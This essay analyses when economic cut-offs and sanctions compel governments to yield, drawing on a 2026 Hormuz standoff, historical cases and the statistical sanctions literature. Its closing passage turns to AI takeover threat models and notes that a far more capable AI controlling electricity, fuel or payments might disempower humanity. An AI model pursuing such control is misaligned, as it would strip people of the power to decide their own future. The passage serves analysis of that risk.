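Press TV's *Iran turns Strait of Hormuz into Washington’s biggest dilemma* (2026) argues that Iran's hold on the strait forces the United States to choose between an increasingly costly war and Iran's seven conditions. It blames the war for high energy prices, inflation and the Republicans' defeat in the November midterm elections. Press TV is Iranian state television and has reason to describe the closure as a triumph, but part of its case is sound. After nine months, the world's most powerful navy has not made the strait safe for ordinary commercial traffic, and the attack that killed Iran's leader has not produced a settlement on American terms.

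But Iran has not compelled the United States to accept its aims, and Washington has not met the seven conditions. Iran has only partly frustrated American aims, since about three-quarters of the Gulf's pre-war exports were moving again by October. The closure has been more effective as a threat to shipping and oil prices than as a way of keeping oil from its enemies' customers.

American officials maintain that a longer standoff favors them, and said in August that they could continue the blockade indefinitely. They would have reason to say this even if it were untrue, to discourage Iran from waiting them out. The blockade does seem to be doing lasting harm, however. In November the IEA lowered its forecast of world oil supply growth for 2027, partly because it expected less oil from Iran. Fuel shortages and bread rationing also suggest lasting harm.

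Yet Iran has become less accommodating as the harm has grown. In June it agreed to reopen the strait as part of a deal. By October it had seven conditions, and in November it ordered a tighter closure. Rezaei's threat to break the blockade could mean that the government is confident, or that it fears it will be weaker next year. Japan's leaders had the same fear in 1941, and their dwindling oil was a reason to attack.

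The evidence so far best supports a third view, that each government can bear the harm for longer than the other expected. The decision rule helps to explain why. Substitution and escorts have offset much of the American side's loss, and the economy is still growing. Iran's rulers face a heavier loss, but they have more at stake. The strait is their strongest means of pressuring a country that has just attacked them, and reopening it without firm guarantees would leave them exposed to another attack. Assurance is low on both sides because the June agreement collapsed so quickly, and Press TV questions whether Washington can be trusted to honour another one.

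This balance may not last. The oil market is less able to absorb a disruption than it was in February, so a successful attack on the Saudi pipeline or the escorted tankers would do more damage now than in the spring. If the alternative routes stay open, though, the American position should improve. The IEA forecasts a surplus of about 3.8 million barrels a day in 2027, and the Emirates expect to open more pipeline capacity in the middle of that year. Iran can expect no comparable relief while the blockade continues, so it has a reason to disrupt the new routes before they are secure.

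If both governments lifted their closures together, as they did in June, neither would have to give way first. Qatar, Oman and Pakistan have tried to mediate, and in late November Qatar's prime minister pressed the American vice-president, JD Vance, and secretary of state, Marco Rubio, to restart the talks. Any new agreement would need a way to keep a single tanker attack from bringing back both closures.

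## How often economic sanctions succeed

The cut-offs described so far are famous, and famous cases may not be typical. *Economic Sanctions* (Felbermayr, Morgan and colleagues, 2024), a review of the statistical evidence, reports that thirty years earlier most political scientists thought sanctions did not work. They had mostly studied disputes that had become long and prominent because the target had not given in, such as the American embargo on Cuba. Researchers have since compiled lists of hundreds of cases and counted the successes. The success rates they report range from under 5 percent to 56 percent, mainly because they disagree about what counts as a success and which disputes belong on the list.

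### Scoring the result and the contribution

In 1985, Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott and Kimberly Ann Elliott published the first large count of how often sanctions succeed, which they expanded in 1990. They scored each case from 1 to 4 on how far the sanctioning side achieved its aim and on how much the sanctions contributed. They multiplied the two scores and called the case a success if the product was 9 or more, which requires at least a 3 on both. A case in which the target gave in completely (4) but sanctions played only a minor part (2) scored 8 and counted as a failure.

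The 1990 edition of *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* counted 40 successes in 115 cases since 1914. It reported a success rate of 34 percent rather than 35 because its tally included five cases twice, giving 41 successes in 120. The 2007 edition (Hufbauer, Schott and colleagues, 2007) extended the list to 2000 and divided some cases by target, phase or aim. It counted 70 successes in 204 observations, also 34 percent.

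The contribution score greatly affects the success rate. Judged by the policy result alone, 54 percent of the observations were successes, so in about a fifth of all observations the holder got at least part of what it wanted without much help from sanctions. Scoring the contribution requires judging what the target would have done without sanctions, and experts can reasonably disagree about that. The threshold for success, a score of 9, is also fairly low. Hufbauer and colleagues explain that it means only that sanctions made a modest contribution to a goal the holder partly achieved, often with some political damage. The National Academies' *International Conflict Resolution After the Cold War* (2000) notes that both sides of the argument over sanctions cite the study, perhaps for these reasons.

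### Pape's recount

Pape went through the 40 successes in the 1990 edition and accepted five of them:

| Pape's verdict | Cases |
|---|---|
| Force, or the threat of it, decided the outcome | 18 |
| The target made no meaningful concession | 8 |
| The dispute was commercial | 6 |
| The evidence does not settle the matter | 3 |
| Sanctions succeeded | 5 |

South Vietnam in 1963 is one of the 18 cases that Pape attributes to force. The 1990 edition counted it as one in which American economic pressure destabilised a government. But President Ngo Dinh Diem fell because his own generals killed him, after American officials had told them that the United States would recognise and support a new regime. In another of the 18, the League of Nations' dispute with Greece in 1925, the League considered economic sanctions but rejected them in favour of a show of naval force.

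The American sanctions on Iran during the hostage crisis of 1979 to 1981 are among the eight cases without a meaningful concession. Iran released the hostages, but to get them back the United States had to lift its sanctions, freeze the deposed shah's assets and bar American firms from pursuing claims against Iran. In Pape's view, Iran had coerced the United States.

Pape leaves out commercial disputes, such as those over tariffs or compensation for a nationalised mine, because in these the target government has to work out which course will make it richer. Under political sanctions, a government already knows that it would be richer if it gave in, and has to decide whether its aim is worth the loss.

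Most of the five surviving successes were small. The Soviet Union released six British prisoners in 1933, Canada decided in 1979 not to move its embassy in Israel to Jerusalem, and El Salvador agreed in 1987 not to free three men convicted of murdering Americans. South Korea cancelled a plant for reprocessing nuclear fuel in the 1970s, although Pape finds the reasons unclear. The most substantial success was in Nepal. India partly closed the border after Nepal bought anti-aircraft guns from China, and thirteen months later Nepal's king handed power to a government that agreed to consult India on defence, though Pape thinks the struggle for democracy inside Nepal mattered more. Five successes in 115 cases is a rate of just over 4 percent, or 6 percent after Pape removes 30 entries he thinks should never have been on the list.

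Elliott replied in 1998 that Pape had misunderstood the purpose of the study, which was to determine whether and how sanctions contributed to an outcome, not whether they caused it. Pape defended his original findings in *Why Economic Sanctions Still Do Not Work* (1998). In a letter later that year, which Baldwin quotes, he added that a target's suffering does not turn a failure into a success.

Elliott's question is more useful to a government that plans to combine sanctions with diplomacy or troops. Pape's is closer to whether a cut-off alone can compel a target, and the 34 percent figure overstates how often that happens. But his own count is probably a little too low. He attributes the British and French retreat from Suez to Soviet nuclear threats, although Britain announced its withdrawal four weeks after those threats, when it was running out of dollars. Counting Suez as a success for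 sanctions would raise his total from five to six, and it would be the most important of them.

Baldwin argues that sanctions should be judged against the alternatives. He points out that estimates of how often states win the wars they start range from 40 to 72 percent, and he distrusts even these estimates because they ignore what the wars cost.

### Targets that yield to a threat

Both counts consist mainly of sanctions that a holder imposed, so the selection effect may distort them. Suppose a government threatens 100 others with sanctions. Thirty yield at once, and 14 of the other 70 yield after it imposes sanctions on them. A researcher who lists only imposed sanctions will find 14 successes in 70 cases, or 20 percent. One who also counts the threats will find 44 in 100.

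The 14 that yield late may have refused at first because they hoped that the threat was a bluff.

To measure this effect, Morgan, Bapat and Kobayashi (2014), in *Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions 1945-2005*, gathered 1,412 cases in which a government threatened or imposed sanctions and demanded some change. In 845 of them the holder imposed sanctions, and in the other 567 it only threatened to. They know how 1,024 of the cases ended. The rest were still going on or left no clear record. The success rate depends on how one treats those missing outcomes and on whether a negotiated settlement is a success:

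| What counts as success | Successes | Share of all cases | Share of cases with a known outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target gave in, wholly or partly | 384 | 27.2% | 37.5% |
| Target gave in or the two sides settled | 576 | 40.8% | 56% |
| Coders judged that the holder did better than the target | 454 | 32.2% | 44% |

The 56 percent figure is the highest in this literature, but it may overstate how often sanctions compel submission. The holder usually gives something up in a settlement too, so a settlement may show bargaining rather than submission. Leaving out unknown outcomes also raises the rate if sanctions are failing in most of the long, unresolved disputes.

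Of the 576 successes under the broader definition, 262 came at the threat stage, which confirms that many targets yield before sanctions begin. But the effect on the success rate is smaller than in the example. If unknown outcomes count as failures, imposed sanctions succeeded in 314 of 845 cases, or 37 percent, compared with 41 percent for threats and sanctions together. The example assumed that the holder carries out every threat the target refuses. In the data, about 305 threats led neither to sanctions nor to any recorded success, and these empty threats lower the combined rate.

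The data may still understate what threats achieve, because Morgan and colleagues include only explicit ones. A government planning to invade a neighbour or test a nuclear weapon can expect sanctions without anybody mentioning them, and if it quietly drops the plan, the case cannot be counted in any list. Felbermayr and colleagues suggest that such unspoken threats might be the most effective of all.

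There is indirect evidence that some threats succeeded without sanctions being imposed. Large countries are now much more likely to sanction small countries than to sanction other large ones, but before the 1970s they were slightly less likely to. Felbermayr and colleagues suspect that small countries used to give in when threatened, so the sanctions never happened. As world trade grew, small countries gained other trading partners and more of them could refuse. This is only one interpretation of the pattern, but if it is right, threats against small countries have become less effective.

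### Trade disputes and political demands

Of the 1,412 cases, 672 (48 percent) were purely about trade. Many resemble the disputes over tariffs and market access that Pape excludes. The United States was the main holder in about 48 percent of cases but also the most frequent target, followed by Japan and South Korea. These countries were disputing the terms of business with partners they intended to keep. Their concessions are weak evidence about whether a government would give up territory or power.

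Morgan and colleagues report no separate success rate for the 740 political cases. If targets gave in in 50 percent of trade disputes, a figure assumed only for illustration, the rate for political disputes would have to be about 26 percent to produce the overall 37.5 percent. A large group of easier cases could therefore raise the average well above the rate for political disputes.

The political cases also include many modest demands. In the early 2000s the United States threatened a series of countries that had joined the International Criminal Court, because it wanted them to sign agreements exempting Americans from prosecution. Each target counts as a separate case, so this one American policy accounts for 71 of the 740.

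Sanctions by several countries succeeded more often than sanctions by one. Under the strict definition, targets gave in to 51 percent of multilateral efforts with a known outcome (170 of 335) and 31 percent of unilateral ones (214 of 689). A coalition can cut the target off from more of its other suppliers and customers. But governments choose which efforts to join, and they may prefer those with reasonable demands and weak targets, so cooperation may not explain the whole gap.

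Hufbauer and colleagues, whose list is meant to exclude trade disputes, found no such gap. On their four-point scale, international cooperation averaged 2.1 in both successes and failures. They think countries imposing sanctions seek allies mainly for ambitious demands, which are harder to win anyway. Among attempts to weaken a country's military or win another major concession, cooperation was higher in the successes. They also warn that recruiting allies takes time and can weaken the sanctions.

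### Results by aim

The size of the demand has a clearer relationship with success. Hufbauer and colleagues divide their 204 observations like this:

| Aim | Successes | Observations | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modest change of policy, such as freeing a prisoner | 22 | 43 | 51% |
| Change of government, or democracy | 25 | 80 | 31% |
| Ending a minor military venture | 4 | 19 | 21% |
| Weakening the target's military | 9 | 29 | 31% |
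| Other major change, including surrender of territory | 10 | 33 | 30% |

Some of the groups are small, so the difference between 21 and 31 percent means little, but the difference between modest demands and all the others is large enough to take seriously. Holders also made less effort in the modest cases, rarely adding military pressure or recruiting allies, and still succeeded about half the time.

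The largest list of sanctions, the Global Sanctions Data Base, contains 1,547 cases from 1950 to 2023. Its verdicts come from public documents and official announcements by those imposing the sanctions, who have an interest in describing them as successful. The most common aim is to defend human rights, with 455 cases. About 40 percent of these are still in force, about 40 percent ended in total or partial success, 5 percent in a settlement and 15 percent in failure. Those imposing the sanctions therefore reported at least partial success in about two-thirds of the human rights cases that have ended.

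The same database shows worse results for larger aims. Attempts to destabilise a government failed more often than they succeeded or led to a settlement, and sanctions meant to prevent a war did better than those meant to stop one under way. Demands to change a specific policy also failed often, so the pattern is imperfect. But holders that asked for a change of government usually failed in both lists, which rely on different judges and cover different periods.

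Sanctions that succeed tend to do so early. In Hufbauer and colleagues' data, successful episodes lasted an average of 4.4 years and failed ones 8.4 years. Pape found an average of 14 months for cases he coded as successful or indeterminate, and 30 months for those decided by force. Part of this difference is unavoidable because success ends an episode. Still, these figures don't support the hope that a target that has held out for years will give in if the holder keeps waiting.

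### Why harm often fails to bring compliance

Sanctions usually do serious economic damage. Felbermayr and colleagues find that they reduce the target's trade, investment and growth, often for years after they are lifted, while the sanctioning country's own losses tend to be small and brief. Sanctions succeed much less often than they cause serious damage, so damage alone is not enough to make a target comply.

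Hufbauer and colleagues disagree with Pape about whether sanctions work better when they do more economic damage. Excluding Iraq, whose losses were far larger than any other target's, Hufbauer and colleagues found that successful sanctions cost the target an average of 3.3 percent of its national output and failed ones 1.6 percent. For major demands other than regime change or weakening the target's military, the averages were 5.5 percent for successes and 0.7 percent for failures. Pape found no statistically significant relationship between the target's loss and success, and he coded the six costliest episodes he examined as failures.

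Much of this disagreement is about whether sanctions or force produced the outcome. The 1990 edition had counted four of those six episodes as successes (Biafra, Iran in 1951, Rhodesia and Suriname). In Pape's account, an army overran Biafra, a coup backed by Britain and the United States overthrew Iran's government, and guerrillas forced Rhodesia and Suriname to concede. Holders that care enough to inflict heavy economic losses may also be more willing to use or support force. If so, heavier losses would be followed by success more often even if the losses themselves persuaded nobody to concede. But Pape's analysis included only five successes, too few to rule out that heavier losses do make success more likely.

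Felbermayr and colleagues suggest that the two findings can be reconciled if the loss matters only in relation to the stake, as in the decision rule. Researchers can estimate losses from trade figures, but they have no comparable measure of how much a government values a province. A study that compares only losses will therefore mix targets that had little reason to resist with targets that had strong reasons to.

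The target's type of government also seems to matter. In Hufbauer and colleagues' data, sanctions succeeded 47 percent of the time against democracies and 28 percent of the time against autocracies, although their more detailed statistical tests only modestly support this pattern. One analysis of the Global Sanctions Data Base also found that countries were more likely to comply if they were more democratic, more equal and less politically stable. Rulers of such countries probably find it harder to ignore the people sanctions hurt.

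Third countries can also make the loss much smaller than the holder intended. European countries were the largest buyers of Russian crude before Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, but by early 2023 they were buying almost none. China and India's combined share of Russia's crude exports rose from 26 percent in 2021 to close to 75 percent by the first quarter of 2023. They paid less than the Europeans had, so Russia lost income on each barrel, but it kept most of the trade.

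The arithmetic is similar to that of the 1973 embargo, except that here the buyers are the ones refusing to trade. Suppose an exporter sells 10 barrels a day at $80 each, half of them to countries that then refuse to buy. If it can't find new buyers for those barrels, it loses half its income. If it can sell all 10 barrels to other countries at $60 each, it loses a quarter. The discount is enough reason for those countries to take the extra oil, even if they don't sympathise with the exporter.

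The new trade may include more than diverted cargoes. Felbermayr and colleagues cite an estimate that the costs of trading between Russia and each of China, India and Turkey fell sharply after the invasion. The study found that these closer ties could offset Russia's losses from the sanctions, or even leave it better off overall. This result comes from an economic model and does not mean that Russians felt no loss, but it suggests that estimates based only on Russia's lost trade with the West would overstate the pressure on its government.

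In 2022 almost all scholars expected the sanctions to hurt Russia's economy without making it leave Ukraine, and Russia was still fighting there at the end of 2024. Most of those scholars still supported severe sanctions because they could reduce the chance of further aggression, by Russia or by others, and kept future threats believable. Some evidence supports this deterrent effect, which is distinct from compellence. Hufbauer and colleagues cite a 2007 study in which sanctions on one party to a military conflict made that country, and others in a similar position, slightly less likely to start new conflicts over the next five years.

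A country that imposes sanctions can try to stop third countries from helping the target. In 2014 the French bank BNP Paribas paid an $8.9 billion penalty for processing payments for countries under American sanctions. One study found that American pressure on other countries' trade with Cuba had cost Cuba more than the direct loss of trade with the United States. Felbermayr and colleagues take this as evidence that such pressure works, in that it raises the target's costs. Hufbauer and colleagues are more sceptical, because forcing allies to cooperate tends to cause resentment and evasion. After more than sixty years, Cuba's government has still not given the United States what it wants, so the case is weak evidence that such pressure can compel a government to submit.

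A rival power can prolong a stalemate by helping the target. In Hufbauer and colleagues' data, a third country assisted the target in 23 percent of failures and 11 percent of successes. Episodes with such help lasted more than 13 years on average, compared with less than six for the others. Long disputes probably also make such help more likely, because rivals have more time to step in.

### Deaths associated with sanctions

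Economic loss can also kill people. *Effects of international sanctions on age-specific mortality*, a 2025 study in The Lancet Global Health, looked for such deaths across many countries, not just in one disputed case such as Iraq. It likened the health effects of sanctions to those of armed conflict.

The main difficulty for any such estimate is working out how many people would have died without the sanctions. Holders often sanction governments that are already fighting a war, repressing their people or badly mismanaging their economies, and death rates in those countries may rise even without sanctions. Felbermayr and colleagues criticize much of the research on the economic effects of sanctions for ignoring this problem. To address it, some studies compare each sanctioned country with a similar one that was not sanctioned. Others use a factor that makes sanctions more likely but does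 not otherwise affect the outcome, such as how readily the holder sanctions other countries. Both methods depend on assumptions that researchers cannot fully test with the data.

An average across countries also combines very different measures. In 2023, about 80 percent of country pairs with sanctions between them had no trade restrictions, only measures such as travel bans, arms embargoes and limits on finance. A near-total embargo may badly affect child mortality, but a travel ban on a few officials is unlikely to affect it. Poor records add to the uncertainty, as the false Iraqi survey showed, and are most likely where the harm is worst.

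These problems make any global total of deaths uncertain, but they do not justify assuming it is low. A high death toll would be a strong moral objection to sanctions, but it would not be evidence that sanctions compel governments to comply.

### Demands for total submission

None of these lists has a category for a demand that a country permanently give up control of its own affairs. Morgan and colleagues sort disputes into fifteen types of issue, from drug trafficking to environmental policy. The closest types are attempts to destabilise a government and to settle a territorial dispute. In Hufbauer and colleagues' table, the closest are demands for a change of government or another major concession, which succeeded about 30 percent of the time.

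Even that 30 percent depends heavily on cases that involved force. The 1990 edition listed 11 cases in which sanctions had helped to destabilise a government, and Pape accepted none of them. He attributed five to coups with foreign backing, two to military defeat and two to military threats. One was a trade dispute between the Soviet Union and Finland. The last was Lesotho, a small country surrounded by South Africa. South Africa closed the border and sent in commandos at the same time, and Pape could not say which had brought the government down.

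A few chokepoint holders demanded something close to total submission. India wanted the princely state of Hyderabad to join it in 1948, Nigeria wanted Biafra to give up its independence, and the Allies wanted Germany and Japan to surrender unconditionally in the Second World War. All of them cut off supplies, and all got what they wanted. But Indian troops took Hyderabad in four days, the Nigerian army overran Biafra, the Allies conquered Germany, and Japan surrendered, in Pape's account, because it faced invasion.

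The chance that a cut-off alone could make a country submit completely is therefore probably well below 30 percent, but there are too few cases to say how far below. Success becomes less common as demands grow, and Hufbauer and colleagues observe that complying can sometimes harm a target more than any sanctions could. It is also unclear why there are so few cases. Governments may expect a refusal and so seldom demand total submission without an army ready, or some weak states may have given in so early that nobody recorded a dispute.

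## What separates the cut-offs that worked from those that failed

Counts of hundreds of sanctions can show that modest demands succeed more often than ambitious ones, but not how several conditions combine in one dispute. The table compares the nine cut-offs on the terms of the decision rule and any force used at the same time. The entries for stake and assurance are the least certain because they depend on what leaders believed.

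| Case | Completeness | Harm against substitution | Stake | Blowback | Assurance | Force alongside | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany to the armistice | Leaky until 1917 | Slow harm, partial substitution | Very high | Quarrels with neutrals | Low | Full-scale war | Helped defeat Germany, did not coerce it |
| Germany after the armistice | Nearly total, eased from March 1919 | Hunger already severe, few substitutes | Limited for ships, high for the treaty | Fear of revolution and hatred | Fair | Occupation, threat of renewed war | Ships surrendered; treaty signed, mainly because of defeat |
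| Berlin, 1948–49 | Air open, land leaky | Airlift caught up within months | High | Lost western trade | Low | Threats only | Failed |
| Oil, 1973–74 | Low | Companies spread the shortage | Low for statements, high for withdrawal | None, income rose | Low | None against buyers | Mostly statements |
| Japan, 1941 | Nearly total | Stocks running down, no substitute | Very high | Low until Japan attacked | Low | American rearmament | War |
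| Iraq, 1990–2003 | Nearly total, later leaky | Fast harm, but rulers protected | High | Low | Very low | War in 1991, later threats | Kuwait freed by force, partial disarmament |
| Suez, 1956 | High for emergency dollars | Weeks, no substitute | Low | Low | High | None by the United States | Withdrawal |
| Rare earths, 2025 | High | Weeks against years | Low, reversible | Lost sales, tariff threat | Temporary relief | None | Limited concessions by both sides |
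| Hormuz, 2026 (both closures) | Partial | Much of the Gulf's oil replaced; Iran's losses growing | High for Iran | High oil prices, harm to neighbours | Low | War | Stalemate so far |

The last result could still change. Attacks in the strait were increasing again in early December, according to the Dominican Republic Post's *Why are attacks intensifying in the Strait of Hormuz and what’s next?* (2026).

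Japan in 1941 and Britain in 1956 make the most useful comparison. Both times, the United States withheld something the target needed and could not replace in time, oil for Japan and loans for Britain, with little immediate harm to itself. Britain had much less to give up by complying and could expect prompt relief if it did. Japan could also use its navy to seize oil fields, while Britain could not obtain loans by force.

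### Why "essential" goods are easier to lose than they look

The economist Mancur Olson asked in *The Economics of the Wartime Shortage* (1963) how Britain, which relied heavily on imported food, had survived the Napoleonic War and both world wars without famine. He concluded that no good is essential in itself, and that it is "the type of use that distinguishes a necessity from a luxury". Every good has some uses that matter a great deal and others that people can easily give up, so a country facing a shortage need only give up the least valuable ones.

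Suppose a country uses 100 barrels of oil a day. The 40 least valuable barrels, burned on pleasure trips, are worth 1 each. The next 30 take people to work and are worth 3 each, and the last 30 keep farms, hospitals and the army running and are worth 20 each. All the oil is worth 40 + 90 + 600, or 730. If a cut-off removes 40 barrels and the government stops the pleasure trips, the country loses 40, which is about 5 percent of the oil's total value. If it removes 70 barrels, the country loses 130, or 18 percent. The last 30 barrels provide the remaining 82 percent.

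Leaks therefore matter more than their size suggests. In the decision rule, *s* is the share of the loss that the target can offset, and here a leak of 30 percent of the supply offsets 82 percent of the loss. The 1973 shortage was much smaller than 70 percent, and the Dutch government met it partly by banning Sunday driving, the kind of use Olson thought a country could do without.

Olson's other main example was the American bombing of Schweinfurt, where a few factories supplied about half of Germany's ball bearings. The raids of 1943 largely destroyed them, but according to VoxEU, German war production hardly suffered. Many machines had ball bearings where plain bearings would do, so manufacturers saved the remaining ball bearings for machines that needed them while the government rebuilt capacity elsewhere. Britain adapted similarly when its food imports fell in the Second World War. By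 1942 they were at half the rate of the war's first months, yet calories per person stayed about the same and child deaths fell below their 1939 rate.

Olson accepted that substitution has limits. It works best when a country is rich and loses only part of its supply. Some countries that grew more of their own food than Britain went hungry in the war because they were poorer and had fewer luxuries to give up. Giving up luxuries also can't make up for the loss of a whole food supply. Olson's example of a limit was German oil. Germany lost access to Romania's oil fields in August 1944 while bombers were wrecking its synthetic oil plants, and by December its army was planning an offensive that relied on capturing Allied fuel.

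Substitution also takes time. Olson criticised economic models that assumed factories always need inputs in fixed proportions, because firms redesign products and find new suppliers over months or years. But the assumption is nearly right over a few weeks, as carmakers short of magnets found in 2025.

Substitution also gets more expensive the longer it goes on. *Do Economic Warfare and Sanctions Work?* (Broadberry and Harrison, 2025) extends Olson's argument over several periods. The target first uses up its stocks and its cheapest substitutes, so each further round of savings costs more. Preparing can even leave a country more exposed to each further loss of imports. Before the Second World War, Germany, Italy and Japan cut the imports that were easiest to do without, so what they still imported was mostly oil, ores and other goods they could not replace at any price.

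Rulers can shift most of the growing hardship onto civilians, as they did in Germany and Iraq, for as long as civilians have anything left to give up. This helps explain why long cut-offs have been better at weakening armies than at changing governments' minds. In all five collapses that Broadberry and Harrison describe, from France in 1814 to Japan in 1945, the loser was also being beaten in battle.

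### Unequal dependence and central hubs

Olson explains how much a target loses, but the holder of a chokepoint loses too. In *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945), the economist Albert Hirschman argued that the power that comes from trade depends on unequal dependence between countries. If trade between two countries makes up 40 percent of the smaller one's commerce and 2 percent of the larger one's, ending it would hurt the smaller country far more. The larger country can therefore credibly threaten to stop trading and can sustain the stoppage for longer.

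Two economists recently tested Hirschman's ideas with trade data. Their measure compares how much each country depends on the other's goods and gives more weight to goods that are hard to replace. Harvard's *When Global Trade Is About More Than Money* (2025) reports that, by this measure, China has outsized power over its trading partners, while the United States has less than the size of its economy would suggest. This fits the rare-earth dispute, in which the goods were worth little but buyers had no other supplier.

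Japan depended on American oil far more than the United States depended on anything Japanese, yet the 1941 embargo did not make Japan submit, so unequal dependence cannot explain the outcome. In *Beyond asymmetry*, Hirschman (1978) later criticised his own theory as one-sided, arguing that the weaker country has a strong reason to concentrate on escaping its dependence, while the stronger one has many other concerns. Japan had been trying to escape its dependence for years, and the embargo made the attempt urgent.

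*Weaponised interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) looks at whole networks instead of pairs of countries, and argues that networks of finance and communication tend to form around a few hubs. Newcomers usually join the service with the most users because they can reach more people there, which makes it more attractive to the next newcomer. A bank that leaves on its own can no longer deal easily with the banks that stay. Companies build these hubs for efficiency, but a government with legal authority over one can use it against other countries.

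A hub gives the government that controls it two kinds of power. The government can watch what passes through, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which a few guards could observe everyone. It can also shut others out, which they call the chokepoint effect. Britain could watch in 1914 because so much of the world's trade, finance and insurance ran through London, which helps explain how its blockade committee knew so much about neutral cargoes. SWIFT, the messaging service that banks use to arrange transfers, is a modern example of a hub used in both ways. American officials used its records to trace terrorist funds after 2001, and the United States and Europe made it disconnect Iranian banks in 2012, according to Lawfare.

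Control of a hub has limits too. The United States needed European agreement to use SWIFT as a chokepoint. It could watch much of the world's internet traffic, but it lacked the domestic institutions to order other countries cut off. Farrell and Newman exclude ordinary commodities with many suppliers from their argument, which fits the failure of the selective oil embargo in 1973. Magnets are closer to a hub, since China makes nearly all of the most widely used kind.

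Controlling a hub makes a cut-off harder to evade, but it does not make the demand smaller or the holder's promises more believable. Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, defines this kind of power as a "bargaining advantage", which falls short of obedience. In 2015, three years after its banks lost access to SWIFT, Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme, and the financial pressure probably helped. In 2018 the United States left the agreement and restored its sanctions, which gave Iran's leaders a reason to doubt that a second agreement would last.

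### How fear of a cut-off changes the target

Hirschman's point about escape applies even before a cut-off begins. Nicholas Mulder's *The Economic Weapon* (2022) argues that between the world wars, fear of blockade pushed several states towards self-sufficiency and conquest. The League of Nations, founded in 1920, could impose sanctions on aggressors, and the blockade of Germany had made that threat frightening. In an interview, *The Rise of Sanctions as a Tool of Modern War* (Bashir, 2023), Mulder explains that German nationalists and supporters of the League both exaggerated the damage the blockade had done. The nationalists wanted to discredit the peace settlement, and the League's supporters wanted to scare future aggressors.

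The threat of sanctions restrained some smaller states. Mulder told the Hoover Institution that Yugoslavia in 1921 and Greece in 1925 backed down when threatened, and that the danger of losing oil helped keep Spain out of the Axis in 1940. The Greek case is doubtful, since Pape attributes that outcome to naval force.

Large industrial states responded differently because they had some hope of supplying themselves. The League imposed sanctions on Italy after it invaded Ethiopia in 1935, and Italy moved closer to Germany. In 1936 Germany began its Four-Year Plan under Hermann Göring. According to ChinaTalk's *How the Drive for Autarchy Caused WWII*, the plan aimed to free Germany from imported fuel within 18 months and make it ready for a war of conquest within four years. Where domestic production could not replace imports, conquest offered another source. Fear of blockade was one reason Hitler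 wanted the Soviet Union's farmland and oil fields.

In Mulder's view, the aggressors of the Second World War already wanted conquest, and fear of a cut-off made them act sooner. This claim is hard to test, because the Depression and nationalist ideology also pushed governments towards self-sufficiency. The economic historian Mark Harrison finds Mulder's book largely persuasive, but objects in *Nicholas Mulder, The Economic Weapon* (2023) that it does not separate the effects of the 1914 blockade from those of combat and mobilisation. That weakens the book's account of the First World War more than its account of the 1930s, which depends on what leaders believed the blockade had done.

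If Mulder is right, repeated threats weaken the chokepoint holder's position over time. The target builds its own supply, finds new partners or seizes what it lacks, so the next cut-off does less damage. Mulder sees the same danger in American controls on advanced chip sales to China, because once China can make its own chips, the United States can no longer threaten to withhold them.

### Which conditions the cases support

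The best-supported explanation is that cut-offs work more often when they demand little of the target. All the clear concessions were limited, including Germany's handover of ships in 1919, Japan's second statement on Israel in 1973, Britain's withdrawal from Egypt and the American suspension of a rule on subsidiaries. No government gave up a conquest or a war it still hoped to win because of a cut-off alone. The large statistical datasets support the same conclusion. But a small demand does not guarantee success. In 1973 the Dutch refused even to issue a statement, under an embargo that was barely hurting them.

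The cases also support the idea that a cut-off has to hurt the target before substitutes arrive. That happened at Suez and in the dispute over rare earths. Substitutes arrived in time in Berlin, in the Netherlands, and in Britain when Germany tried to starve it in 1917, and those cut-offs failed. Making a cut-off complete seems to matter mainly because it removes substitutes, though Japan and Iraq had few substitutes and still refused to submit.

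The evidence on assurance is more one-sided. Low assurance accompanied refusal in several cases, and the Dutch records and Japanese debates show that leaders worried about further demands. Evidence that assurance helps secure submission comes mostly from Suez and the exchange of German ships for food. The United States gave way over rare earths in return for only temporary relief, perhaps because its own concessions were also temporary. If so, targets need less assurance when they can reverse their concessions, but the only evidence for this is the rare-earths truce and the short-lived reopening of Hormuz.

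Blowback on the side imposing the cut-off has the weakest support as an explanation for failure. It probably helped to end the Soviet blockade of Berlin, and it hurt the Arab oil exporters in 1967. But in 1973 the exporters were earning more than before and still did not get what they wanted.

The nine cases suggest that a holder needs force, or a believable threat of it, when the stake is high. Broadberry and Harrison go further and conclude that economic pressure is ineffective without force. Suez and rare earths, which are not among their case studies, suggest that this is too strong. Broadberry and Harrison allow that a great superiority of power can replace force, and the United States had that over Britain at Suez, but an exception that broad would cover almost any success.

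### How much nine cases can prove

Nine chosen cases are a poor basis for a general law. Even if each of the table's six conditions could only be high or low, there would be 64 combinations, and nine cases can cover at most nine of them. The selection effect also applies, since most of these cases are famous for lasting a long time or ending in war. It is fairer to judge a country's stake from the demand itself than from hindsight, because concluding that Britain's stake was small from the fact that it gave way would make the explanation circular. Leaving Port Said was a smaller demand than leaving China.

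The cases are also not independent of each other, because chokepoint holders and their targets learn from earlier ones. Japan's leaders had studied what happened to Germany, and the reserves that softened the Hormuz crisis exist because of the 1973 oil embargo. A condition that mattered in one decade may therefore matter less in the next.

Nine cases are too few to show how often a given combination of conditions succeeds, but even a few cases can refute a sweeping claim. Japan and Iraq count against the claim that a sufficiently complete cut-off will make any government obey.

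Two other cases partly test this comparison. During the American Civil War, the Confederacy held back its cotton, hoping that shortages would bring Britain in on its side. Britain could buy cotton elsewhere and the Confederacy needed the money, so the comparison predicts that the embargo would fail, and it did. In 1921, Yugoslavia was a small state facing a much stronger coalition over a limited foreign adventure. It backed down when threatened, before sanctions were imposed, as the comparison would also predict.

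South Africa is a harder test, because its white rulers eventually gave up their monopoly of power, about as high a stake as a government can have. They had held out under sanctions for decades by redirecting trade, making synthetic oil and shifting much of the cost onto African workers. Broadberry and Harrison attribute the outcome to sanctions combined with armed insurgency and mass resistance. This fits the claim that sanctions must be combined with force when the stakes are high, but nobody has shown how much the sanctions contributed.

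## How a far more capable AI holding the chokepoints would differ

In every case so far, the government holding the chokepoint needed officials, soldiers and traders to close it. Those people could cheat, tire of the effort or let goods through for a friend. An AI far more capable than people might have none of these weaknesses. Some accounts of AI catastrophe therefore treat control of a few essential supplies, such as electricity, fuel or payments, as enough to disempower humanity, meaning to take away people's power to decide their own future.

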